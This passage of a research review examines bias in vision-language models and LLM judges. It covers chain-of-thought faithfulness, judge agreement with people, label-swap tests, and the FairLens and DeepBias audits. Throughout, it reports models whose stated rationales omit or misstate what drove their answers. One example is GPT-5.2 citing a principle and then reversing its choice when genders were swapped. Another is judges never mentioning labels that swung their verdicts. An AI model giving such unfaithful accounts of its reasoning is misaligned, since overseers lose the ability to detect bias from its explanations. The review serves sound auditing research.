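### What the tests show about images

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran the closest test for VLMs. They asked 12 models whether celebrities in CelebA had blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in CelebA, so a model that relies on gender should do worse on blond men and on women with other hair colours. For comparison, they asked the same models to classify birds as waterbirds or land birds, against backgrounds that did or did not match the type of bird. GPT-4.1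 then judged whether each rationale relied on gender or on the background. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Hair accuracy, typical and atypical gender | Rationale relies on gender | Bird accuracy, matching and mismatched background | Rationale relies on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 94%, 88% | 0% | 97%, 49% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92%, 82% | 0% | 98%, 75% | 88% |
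| LLaVA-CoT | 94%, 87% | 0% | 95%, 36% | 94% |
| QVQ-72B | 93%, 85% | 1% | 96%, 62% | 88% |
| o4-mini | 93%, 86% | 0% | 96%, 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 87% | 0% | 97%, 90% | 70% |

Eleven of the 12 models were less accurate when gender was atypical for the hair colour, but QVQ-72B was the only one whose rationales ever gave gender as a reason. Many models mentioned gender without saying that it affected the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models cite a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, as it does when a lake is used to identify a waterbird but not when gender is used to judge hair colour. The size of a cue's influence doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy gap was only slightly larger for birds than for hair, yet it cited the background 70% of the time.

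The hair test did not use matched pairs, so it is weaker than the résumé studies. Photographs of blond men and blond women may differ in lighting or hair shade. If blond men's hair is harder to classify for such reasons, part of the gap is not due to gender, and it was correct to leave gender out of the rationales for that part.

In a separate experiment, Balasubramanian and colleagues used pairs that did not involve social groups. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added cues that pointed to the right or wrong answer. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, cited these cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models cited cues less often when they were in the image than when they were in the question, and hardly ever cited subtle visual cues, such as a thicker box around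 one object. This suggests that a judge may have more trouble detecting bias that comes from a photograph than bias that comes from text.

Some rationales in this experiment supported the right answer and then suddenly switched to the wrong one. A judge could flag such a contradiction even if the rationale never mentioned the cue. However, contradictions were less common with visual cues and rare in the hair test.

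*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight newer open VLMs. The researchers built about 5,300 test cases from about 3,400 photographs, using an image editor to remove one object in each case. They then measured the correlation between how much the removal changed a model's answer probabilities and whether its rationale mentioned the object. A model that mentions objects mainly when they affect its answer would have a high correlation. The average correlations on the two datasets were only 0.20 and 0.13 when the models reasoned before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards.

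The same rationales look far more faithful under a simpler pass-or-fail score, with averages between 0.90 and 0.95. A model fails a case only if removing the object changes its answer and it does not mention the object, and answers rarely change. In a sample of 500 cases, removing the object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer 13.8% of the time when it reasoned before answering, so a model that never mentioned the object would still score about 0.86. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.92 on the full dataset. If the sample is typical, it failed to mention the object in nearly 60% of the cases where its answer changed.

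Even that figure may overstate how unfaithful the explanations are. When the researchers passed the same images through the editor without removing anything, 8.0% of the answers still changed, so more than half of the changes could have happened anyway. When the answer came before the explanation, only 3.6% changed without a removal. Less random variation may partly explain why those explanations looked more faithful.

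None of these studies changes only a person's group in a photograph and then checks the rationale. Chen and colleagues' edited photographs would suit such a test because they vary race and gender but keep the scene fixed. In one of their tasks, the model recommends a salary, so researchers could check whether the figure changes with the person's race or gender while the stated reasons stay the same.

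### When rationales are informative

Some models openly state demographic reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions, Grok's responses counted an applicant's likely minority background as adding diversity, which a judge could easily flag. In lending, they mentioned demographic details but called them irrelevant. A judge might flag these mentions too, although they are not evidence that the details affected the decision.

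Rationales can also refer to some groups more openly than others. In Desai and colleagues' test on faces, terms such as "African American", "turban" and "hijab" appeared often in the rationales, but comparable terms for other groups were largely absent. A judge that relies on such words would detect bias more easily in decisions about some groups than about others.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning is more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can decide first and find a plausible justification later. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They measured whether a model's reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer, and leading models did well on difficult benchmarks. But a rationale can pass this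 test and still hide bias. For example, a loan rationale that cites a high debt ratio contains enough to justify a rejection, even if the model would have approved someone of another religion with the same ratio.

The strongest case for rationales comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a rationale helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions such as whether an employee would soon leave a company. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar person, with and without its rationale. The score is

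(accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a rationale raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 30% of the possible error (0.09/0.30), so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on 7,000 pairs of cases. Their own rationales also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

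However, 5% to 15% of the rationales were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

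Mayne and colleagues checked whether rationales were especially misleading about protected attributes. When the model predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make a misleading rationale more likely, whereas changing their education raised the risk by about 40%. This is encouraging, but it does not show that rationales mention the influence of sex when sex changes the answer. The calculation includes pairs in which the answer stayed the same, and if sex seldom changes the answer, there is seldom any influence to mention. The case descriptions were all text.

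Reasoning may also reduce the bias itself. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), turning on reasoning lowered a GPT model's average implicit-bias score from 0.41 to 0.13, and a Claude model's by a similar amount or more. The changes for Gemini and Llama models were not significant. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, asking for reasoning removed the racial bias that one company's description had caused, but the bias returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

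Training a model to reason does not necessarily make it mention more of the factors that influence its decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a similar model without that training. For each model, their system filtered out about 97% of factors because the model cited them, and it found the same number of unmentioned biases in both.

### Paired tests as a check on the judge

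A paired test measures the decision directly, so developers can use it to find bias that the rationale omits. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a system that does this for each decision. The system neutralises the details that stand in for a protected attribute, scores the applicant again, and reports how much the score changed and which details caused the change. On the Adult census data, the original scores were on average 7.5 points higher than the neutralised scores for the privileged group and 8.0 points lower for the disadvantaged group.

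Removing demographic details is a different test from swapping them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing race and gender changed GPT-4.1's responses by an average of 3.85 logits in either direction, enough to move a 50% chance of "yes" to 98% or 2%. Some of that change could be the same for all groups, so the average does not show how unequally the model treats them, but a separate analysis found that responses were systematically more positive for some groups. With photographs, swapping may be the only practical option, since a face cannot easily be made neutral in race and gender.

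A judge could also read both rationales from a pair. In the loan example, neither rationale gives religion as a reason, but a judge comparing them could notice that the same debt ratio led to a rejection in only one case. Using pairs would at least double the number of decisions the model has to make, and it would reveal bias only for the attributes that developers chose to swap.

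## Tests of the judges themselves

A judge can miss even clear evidence of bias in a rationale, flag harmless text, or react to details it should ignore, such as the writer's gender or the length of the text. Researchers look for the first two errors by comparing the judge's labels with people's. To test for the third, they change one of those details and run the judge again.

### Agreement with people about bias

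Judges agree with people most when the question is narrow. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as favouring a privileged group, favouring a marginalised group or treating both equally. It agreed with a human annotator on 711 of 720 answers (98.8%). The annotator found that 305 answers favoured a group. The judge missed one of these and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 415. However, the only annotator was an author who knew the study's hypotheses, which may have inflated the agreement.

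Open-ended text is harder to judge. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini matched human labels of stereotypes in 188 of 200 responses (94%), and most disagreements were over long, borderline texts. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests for social bias in longer conversations, the judge agreed with the majority of annotators 79% of the time. When annotators reviewed the disagreements and could see the judge's label and explanation, agreement rose to 97%, but a fluent explanation may have persuaded some of them to accept a wrong label.

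*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) is closer to the task of screening a VLM because multimodal models wrote the stories. Two judge models and four people labelled 100 stories for signs of gender bias. The judge models matched the majority human label 82% and 86% of the time on how a story divided status between its characters, but only about 70% of the time on who the main character was.

Studies that use rating scales also report fairly good agreement. *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark of disability bias, reports weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.87. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), the judge's bias scores differed from a person's about as much as two people's differed from each other.

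In DyMT-ESB, the annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time, less often than the judge agreed with their majority. This does not mean the judge is better than a person. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found the same pattern and gives a likely reason: combining several people's ratings removes some of their individual noise.

An overall agreement rate also doesn't show which errors a judge makes. If 10% of rationales are biased, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 90% of the time. *UDHRBench* (2026) counts missed human rights violations and false flags separately. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, a Qatari model, had more misses than false flags. Fanar had between 14 and 20 misses per false flag without examples in the prompt, and about five with them. ChatGPT had more false flags than misses. These ratios depend partly on how many violations the benchmark contains, but they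 suggest that using different judges to screen the same rationales could have quite different consequences. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing a disproportionate share of the violations, so developers need a rule for cases where the judge gives no verdict.

### Whose judgments a judge reproduces

People disagree about what is offensive, so a judge can match one group of annotators better than another. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 annotators who had rated texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale. It compared all the ratings, because averages can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment about men making laws about women's bodies. Both groups gave the same average rating, but all the men chose the second or third point on the scale, while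 two women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive".

The researchers measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other:

similarity = 1 − (average number of steps moved) / 4

In the example, the men's ratings would have to move by one step on average to match the women's, so the similarity is 0.75.

Without any demographic instructions, all 23 models were closest to college-educated annotators, and most matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that developers would use as judges, similarity was 0.047 higher for White than for Black annotators, a modest gap of about a fifth of a step. The gap between men and women was below 0.01.

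Telling models to judge as members of a particular group moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially for offensiveness. Developers therefore cannot rely on such prompts to supply the views of people missing from their annotation team.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) is more reassuring. Across four annotation tasks and three models, the best predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much people disagreed about the text, and the annotator's demographic group mattered less. Both results can be true, because a fifth of a step is small compared with the difference between an obvious case and a contested one. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds demographic misalignment across models and content moderation tasks, but on one dataset different models were closest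 to different groups. Occhipinti and colleagues did not ask anyone whether a text was biased, so the gap could be larger or smaller for a judge that screens rationales.

### Labels that should not affect the verdict

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six judges to choose the better of two texts and explain why. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added invented labels, for example that a woman wrote one text and a man the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. The table shows by how many percentage points the swap changed the share of verdicts for the first story. Positive numbers favour the label named first in the column heading.

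| Judge | New or old text | Educated or uneducated author | Old or young author | Male or female author | Black or White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | 29 | −6 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | 15 | −2 | 8 |

Labels about the date and the author's education had large effects, while gender and ethnicity labels had small ones. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges were effectively neutral on ethnicity. However, three of the four judges in the table favoured stories labelled as having a Black author and none favoured those labelled as having a White author, so a small preference is possible. The figures are also net, so if swapping the labels changed ten verdicts in favour of men and ten in favour of women, the table would show zero.

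The judges' explanations seldom revealed a label's influence. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the date of a story, despite the 71-point effect. The four judges in the table mentioned education in at most 5.5% of their explanations and never mentioned age, gender or ethnicity. Some judges mentioned labels more often when they compared factual answers, but a mention was not good evidence of influence either. Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of those explanations, although swapping the labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. An auditor reading a judge's explanations would therefore face the same problem as a judge reading a VLM's rationales.

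### Explanations that follow the label

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether a judge's explanation follows the evidence. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same language model, so neither was much better than the other. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method. After the judge gave its verdict, the researchers swapped the labels and asked again.

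With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries had not changed. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped, and they still changed 76% to 82%. The researchers' method, Proof-Before-Preference, lowered the share to between 5% and 22%. The method has the judge first write notes on each criterion, supported with quotations. The judge can't change these notes later and must base its scores and verdict on them alone.

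The method also made judges call ties more often, for 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs. A judge that calls most pairs a tie has fewer preferences to reverse. But ties are probably not the whole explanation, because judges given the list of criteria called ties for 71% to 84% of unlabelled pairs and still changed most of their verdicts when the labels changed.

The results on explanations are harder to interpret. When false labels left the verdict unchanged, the explanations still differed from those for unlabelled summaries by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the published formula, these values imply a cosine similarity of about −0.5 to −0.6, which is unusual even for unrelated texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. In a separate comparison, the ordinary prompt produced almost no movement towards false labels,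 which is hard to reconcile with the high rate of changed verdicts. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the large drop in changed verdicts is its most convincing result.

A similar method for bias screening could require the judge to quote the biased passage before deciding whether to flag the rationale. A person could then catch false flags more easily by checking the quotation.

### A benchmark of twelve biases

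JudgeBiasBench measures how often an irrelevant feature turns a correct verdict into a wrong one. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of responses in which people had chosen the better one and altered them to bias the judge towards the worse one, for example by making it longer or more confident. For gender and race, they added a sentence such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better response. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong for six of the 18 judges.

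| Judge | Gender | Race | Average over all biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 18.9% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7% | 29.5% | 22.2% |
| Prometheus-7B, trained as a judge | 27.8% | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Tulu-3-8B, reward model | 33.5% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Reward models, which score each response without writing an explanation, were more sensitive to gender and race than most of the judges that write out their verdicts. This is a concern for small scorers such as the Fairness Reward Model.

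These effects look much larger than those Marioriyad and colleagues found for gender and ethnicity, but that study labelled both texts, whereas Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to only one. A judge might penalise any irrelevant opening, such as "I am a woman" before an answer about arithmetic. A comparison with "I am left-handed" would help to separate this penalty from bias. Irrelevance probably does not explain everything, though, because it should matter about equally for gender and race, and the Tulu model was far more sensitive to race.

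The measure also counts random changes as bias, because it includes only verdicts that were correct at first. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the numbers were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

### Judges that must look at the photograph

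A judge needs the photograph to catch details that a VLM has invented, but having it helps only if the judge uses it. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested this with 26 multimodal judges and about 1,800 samples. Each judge scored a response to a question about an image from 1 to 10. The researchers then replaced the image with a black rectangle or an unrelated picture and asked for a new score. They measured

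sensitivity = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

and counted any increase in the score as zero. A sensitivity of 100% means that the score fell to 1, and 0% means that it did not fall.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68.0% | 95.9% |
| o3 | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with reasoning | 29.3% | 47.6% |
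| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 14.7% | 25.0% |
| Average of all judges | 28.7% | 51.6% |

At the average sensitivity, a response that scored 9 with the right image would still score about 6.7 if a black rectangle replaced the image. The judges were much better at noticing a mismatch between texts. Replacing the question with an unrelated one gave an average sensitivity of 97.6%.

The benchmark does not test social bias, but its results matter for judges that screen rationales about photographs. A missing image is much easier to detect than a misread facial expression, so a judge that misses the absence of an image would probably miss a misread expression too. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are better candidates, although detecting that an image is wrong does not show that they can judge expressions fairly. Even a judge that takes the face into account may have the same stereotype as the VLM and accept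 its claim that the person looks aggressive.

Lee and colleagues prompted three judges to inspect the question, image and response separately before scoring. Average reliability across the benchmark's nine tests rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but hardly changed for LLaVA-Critic-7B. The choice of judge therefore matters more than the prompt.

### Training a judge to ignore irrelevant cues

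Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples in which the worse response had a tempting feature, such as a confident tone, and rewarded the judges for choosing the better response. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that became wrong from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these examples reduced it only to 20.7%, so the examples account for about 10 points of the improvement. Accuracy on unaltered pairs was 72.1%, compared with 73.1% after ordinary training.

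However, the trained judge was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The trained judge may instead have learned to treat a confident tone or an impressive citation as a sign of the worse response. Such a shortcut could be harmful for identity cues, which the training examples also placed in the worse responses. A judge that learned to rate responses lower for containing "I am a woman" would be more biased than before, and an average over 12 biases might not show this.

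Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, corrected judges without retraining them. They found directions in the hidden states that separated ordinary inputs from inputs with misleading cues, then moved the hidden states back along these directions. This restored the original scores, while random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. The directions also helped predict which scores a cue would lower on three unseen benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a method that used only the text. Developers could use these predictions to send doubtful cases to a person, but only if they have access to the judge's internal states. The social identity cues included labels such as "extremist", so the results may not carry over to gender or race.

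### Calibrating a judge on human labels

Calibration uses human-labelled examples to correct a judge's stated confidence without changing the judge. Suppose a judge is 80% confident that each of 200 rationales is biased. People agree that 80 of the 100 rationales that name no social group are biased, but only 50 of the 100 that name one. The judge is overconfident when a rationale names a group, so calibration lowers its confidence for those rationales to 50%.

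*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to judges that choose between two answers. The method, CaLLM, uses the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the answers to find groups of cases in which the judge is consistently over- or underconfident, without needing a list of biases in advance. Across up to five datasets, it reduced calibration error related to answer order by a median of about 64%, to answer length by 60%, and to whether an answer came from the judge's own model family by 46%. The judge's accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

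The method worked best with tens of thousands of human labels, but fewer people have labelled rationales for social bias than have chosen between chatbot answers. Telling CaLLM which answer was longer reduced the remaining error for length by another 32% on average, so developers who suspect a particular bias should tell CaLLM about it. The method can't protect groups missing from the labelled data, and it treats the annotators' labels as correct. If most annotators are White and college-educated, calibration could reinforce the preference that Occhipinti and colleagues found.

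### Several judges and the question of independence

A panel of judges can correct individual mistakes if its members make different ones. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but only 80% if they all make the same errors.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three models from different companies as judges of chatbot responses to users with signs of psychosis. Their agreement with the human consensus (kappa) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. The majority vote reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. A panel would still protect developers who don't know which judge is best from relying on one as weak as Kimi. The study did not cover social bias, where a panel might do better or worse.

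A judge from the same model family as the VLM should not count as independent. Lee and colleagues found that multimodal judges tended to give higher scores to their own responses. Two models from one company may also have learned the same stereotypes from similar training data, in which case the judge would be unlikely to flag the VLM's biased reasoning.

Judges do not always favour models from their own family. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when a label attributed it to a rival's model, while Gemini scored a text about economics 0.28 lower with such a label. Only 19% of Claude Sonnet's bias was consistent from one text to another, compared with 57% and 62% for the judges from OpenAI and Google, so subtracting a fixed amount from Claude's scores would correct little of the bias. Hiding the author's name is simpler, although a judge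 may still recognise its own family's style.

Researchers sometimes check for self-preference by using a second company's model. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write training examples and to verify them, then had a Qwen model repeat the verification. The two models agreed on 83.7% of the examples, which the researchers take as a sign that self-preference had little effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o had accepted 88.1% of the examples. If Qwen had accepted a similar share at random, the two would have agreed 79% of the time.

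A judge from another company is a better check than one from the same family, but may not be fully independent. The 23 models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested came from five families, and all were closest to college-educated annotators. A panel drawn from all five would probably share that tendency, and only labels from a wider range of people could reveal it.

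## Audits that use judges to measure bias in free text

Auditors use judge models to estimate how often a VLM writes something biased. An occasional wrong verdict matters less here than in screening, because the auditor needs a rate, not a decision about each person. But a judge that errs more often on some models, groups or questions can still distort the audit's comparisons. The FairLens benchmark, which Khazaie and colleagues released in September 2026, uses a judge for free text and fixed correct answers for multiple-choice questions, so it shows how closely the two kinds of measurement agree.

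### What FairLens measures

FairLens uses 1,505 cropped face photographs from UTKFace, all of adults aged 25 to 65. Each of the eight VLMs answers 69 questions about every face (38 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended), for a total of 103,845 answers per model.

Khazaie and colleagues score the multiple-choice answers for soundness. The sound answer is the one supported by the evidence in the question, or "Cannot tell" if there isn't enough evidence. If the prompt states that a candidate has enough experience and qualifications for a job and asks whether to invite them to an interview, the sound answer is "Yes". If it asks whether someone who works in aviation is more likely to be a pilot or a flight attendant, the sound answer is "Cannot tell".

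soundness = number of sound answers / number of multiple-choice answers

Average soundness was 82.2% in hiring, 60.0% in law and 56.5% in healthcare. The mix of questions probably explains much of this difference. In hiring, the sound answer is positive for 15 of the 21 questions, so a model that never abstains can still score 71%. In law and healthcare, "Cannot tell" is the sound answer to 15 of their 17 combined questions, so such a model can get at most one in nine right in law and one in eight in healthcare.

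### How the judge flags a reply

For the open-ended questions, the researchers used a metric from DeepEval, a software package for testing language models. According to the metric's documentation page, *Bias*, a language model extracts the opinions in a reply and then labels each one as biased or unbiased.

score = number of unbiased opinions / number of opinions

By default, a reply passes if it scores at least 0.5. A reply with three opinions about a candidate, one of them biased, scores 0.67 and passes. A reply with only the biased opinion scores 0 and fails, so adding unbiased opinions can make a biased reply pass. Confident AI's *Bias*, a manual from the company behind DeepEval, instead defines the score as the share of biased opinions, so auditors need to check which version they are using. Khazaie and colleagues do not state their threshold or which model acted as the judge.

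The metric scores the reply alone, without the photograph, so it cannot detect details that the VLM invented. The rubric covers bias about gender, race or ethnicity, politics and where people live, but not age. The metric can also give a reason for each score, although Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges' explanations often omit what influenced the verdict.

### Where soundness and judged bias disagree

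The table shows averages over the three domains. For 14 questions about roles and conditions that can't be determined from a face, any answer other than "Cannot tell" counts as unsupported.

| Model | Soundness | Unsupported answers | Free-text replies flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
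| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 30.6% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 14.6% |

Models with higher soundness tended to have fewer flagged replies, but not always. InternVL3 had higher soundness than GPT-5.2, yet the judge flagged InternVL3's free text more than five times as often. Khazaie and colleagues conclude that correct multiple-choice answers do not guarantee unbiased free text.

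GPT-5.2 had lower soundness even though it rarely made unsupported guesses. Its weakest domain was hiring, where it scored 67.4% and InternVL3 scored 98.4%. Guessing on all six hiring questions that call for "Cannot tell" would have lowered its score by only 28.6 points, but it lost 32.6. It must therefore have failed some questions where the prompt had already described the candidate as qualified or capable, and because it rarely guessed, most of its hiring errors were probably of this kind. An answer that matches none of the options counts as unsound, so GPT-5.2 may have declined to choose between "Yes" and "No". Excessive caution and stereotyping both lower soundness but need different remedies.

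Llama-3.2-Vision's rate of unsupported answers differed by only 0.7 points between groups, but its average rate of 99% left little room for a larger difference. Qwen2.5-VL gave far fewer unsupported answers but had the widest gap, at 11.7 points. A developer comparing the two models by gap alone would therefore choose Llama-3.2-Vision, which almost never abstains.

### Small gaps and large ratios

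Khazaie and colleagues also compare how often groups receive harmful answers, such as "Suspect" or "Sick". They report both the difference and the ratio between the lowest and highest group rates.

| Model, domain | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, healthcare | Asian, 0.1% | Black, 0.9% | 0.8 points | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | Women, 0.3% | Men, 1.4% | 1.1 points | 4.8 |
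| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | Women, 0.8% | Men, 3.5% | 2.7 points | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, healthcare | Women, 46.2% | Men, 58.0% | 11.8 points | 1.3 |

InternVL3 has the smallest gap in the table and the largest ratio. In 1,000 answers about each group, it would give roughly 8 more harmful answers about Black people than about Asian people. Llama-3.2-Vision would give 118 more about men than about women, though its ratio is much smaller. The gap is more useful for estimating how many people a difference affects, while the ratio shows how unevenly a rare harm is distributed across groups.

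InternVL3's ratio is based on roughly 1 harmful answer in 1,026 about Asian faces and 19 in 2,118 about Black faces. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.2 to 69, and comparing the highest and lowest of five groups tends to exaggerate the ratio. The ratio for Qwen2.5-VL is much more reliable because it is based on roughly 90 harmful answers about women and 500 about men. Khazaie and colleagues give no confidence intervals or significance tests, and list this as a limitation.

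The groups also appear in different photographs, so expression, lighting or visible clothing could explain part of any difference. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by editing only the face.

### Naming a stereotype or endorsing it

Ten of the 31 open-ended questions ask the model to describe other people's mistakes. One asks what concerns a security officer might "incorrectly" have about the person. A model could answer that an officer might wrongly associate the man's beard with extremism, which names a stereotype in order to reject it. Khazaie and colleagues included such prompts to bring out reasoning about appearance even in models that abstain on multiple-choice questions.

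DeepEval's rules exempt views that a reply attributes to a source, but a judge may not apply this exemption reliably when the source is an imaginary officer. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could tell hateful statements from replies that quoted and opposed them. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the opposing replies for real uses of hateful language. Current judges may do better. Under the *DyMT-ESB* rubric, the judge should not flag a reply just for mentioning a stereotype, and the rubric includes an example of a reply that rejects one. The FairLens researchers do not report checking their judge's flags against human labels.

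The ten prompts cannot explain the whole pattern of flags, because none is about hiring, where the judge flagged the largest share of replies. Six are about law and four about healthcare, but the judge flagged about 17% of replies in hiring, 13% in law and 7% in healthcare. Seven of the nine hiring prompts ask what a recruiter would do or think, so a model that predicts a recruiter would favour a man for a pilot's job may be describing discrimination without approving of it. Most of the hiring prompts also ask for a one-sentence explanation, which leaves less room for harmless opinions to offset a biased one.

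The judge flagged replies about men more often than replies about women in every domain (18.6% versus 15.1% in hiring). In hiring, it also flagged replies about White faces more often than replies about Black faces (18.4% versus 15.4%). A flag does not record whether the biased opinion helped or harmed the person, so these figures do not show that the models treated White men worse. The judge also flagged replies about older people more often, although DeepEval's rubric does not include age.

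Judge errors matter most for models whose replies are rarely flagged. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, that could account for all of GPT-5.2's 1.8% rate. Such errors are much too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and CogVLM, unless the judge is reacting to some other difference between their replies, such as length.

*Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025), an earlier audit, tested 15 VLMs with 1,343 questions about news photographs. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the photograph as well as the question and the model's answer and rationale. It scored each reply for bias and for how well it matched the visible evidence. Phi-4 had the best score for matching the evidence but the second-worst for bias. Across the 15 models, the correlation between evidence match and bias was about 0.5, so models that matched the evidence better tended to get worse bias scores.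 Perhaps they said more about the people in the photographs, which gave the judge more to mark as biased.

### Questions that adapt to the model

FairLens uses the same questions for every model, and a model may have learned to handle the obvious ones. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two language-model agents to search for questions that a particular VLM answers badly. It uses multiple-choice answers instead of a judge. Each question asks about a harmful trait or behaviour that the picture cannot establish, and the options are yes, no and an abstention, which is the only answer counted as correct.

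The first agent writes questions and descriptions of people who differ in age, race or gender, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. A question counts as a success if the VLM answers yes or no for any picture, and training makes the agent more likely to write questions like the successful ones. The second agent rewrites each question three times in response to the VLM's answers, for example by adding a situation or a comparison.

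The table shows how often three VLMs abstained on questions designed to reveal age bias.

| Model | Original questions | After training the first agent | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.2% | 83.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3% | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.6% | 82.0% | 51.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL was the best of the three models on the original questions and the worst after the rewrites. The final ranking is less reliable because Li and colleagues tailored the rewritten questions to each model. But the models shared weaknesses, and Qwen2.5-VL abstained on only 31.1% of the questions tailored to InternVL3.

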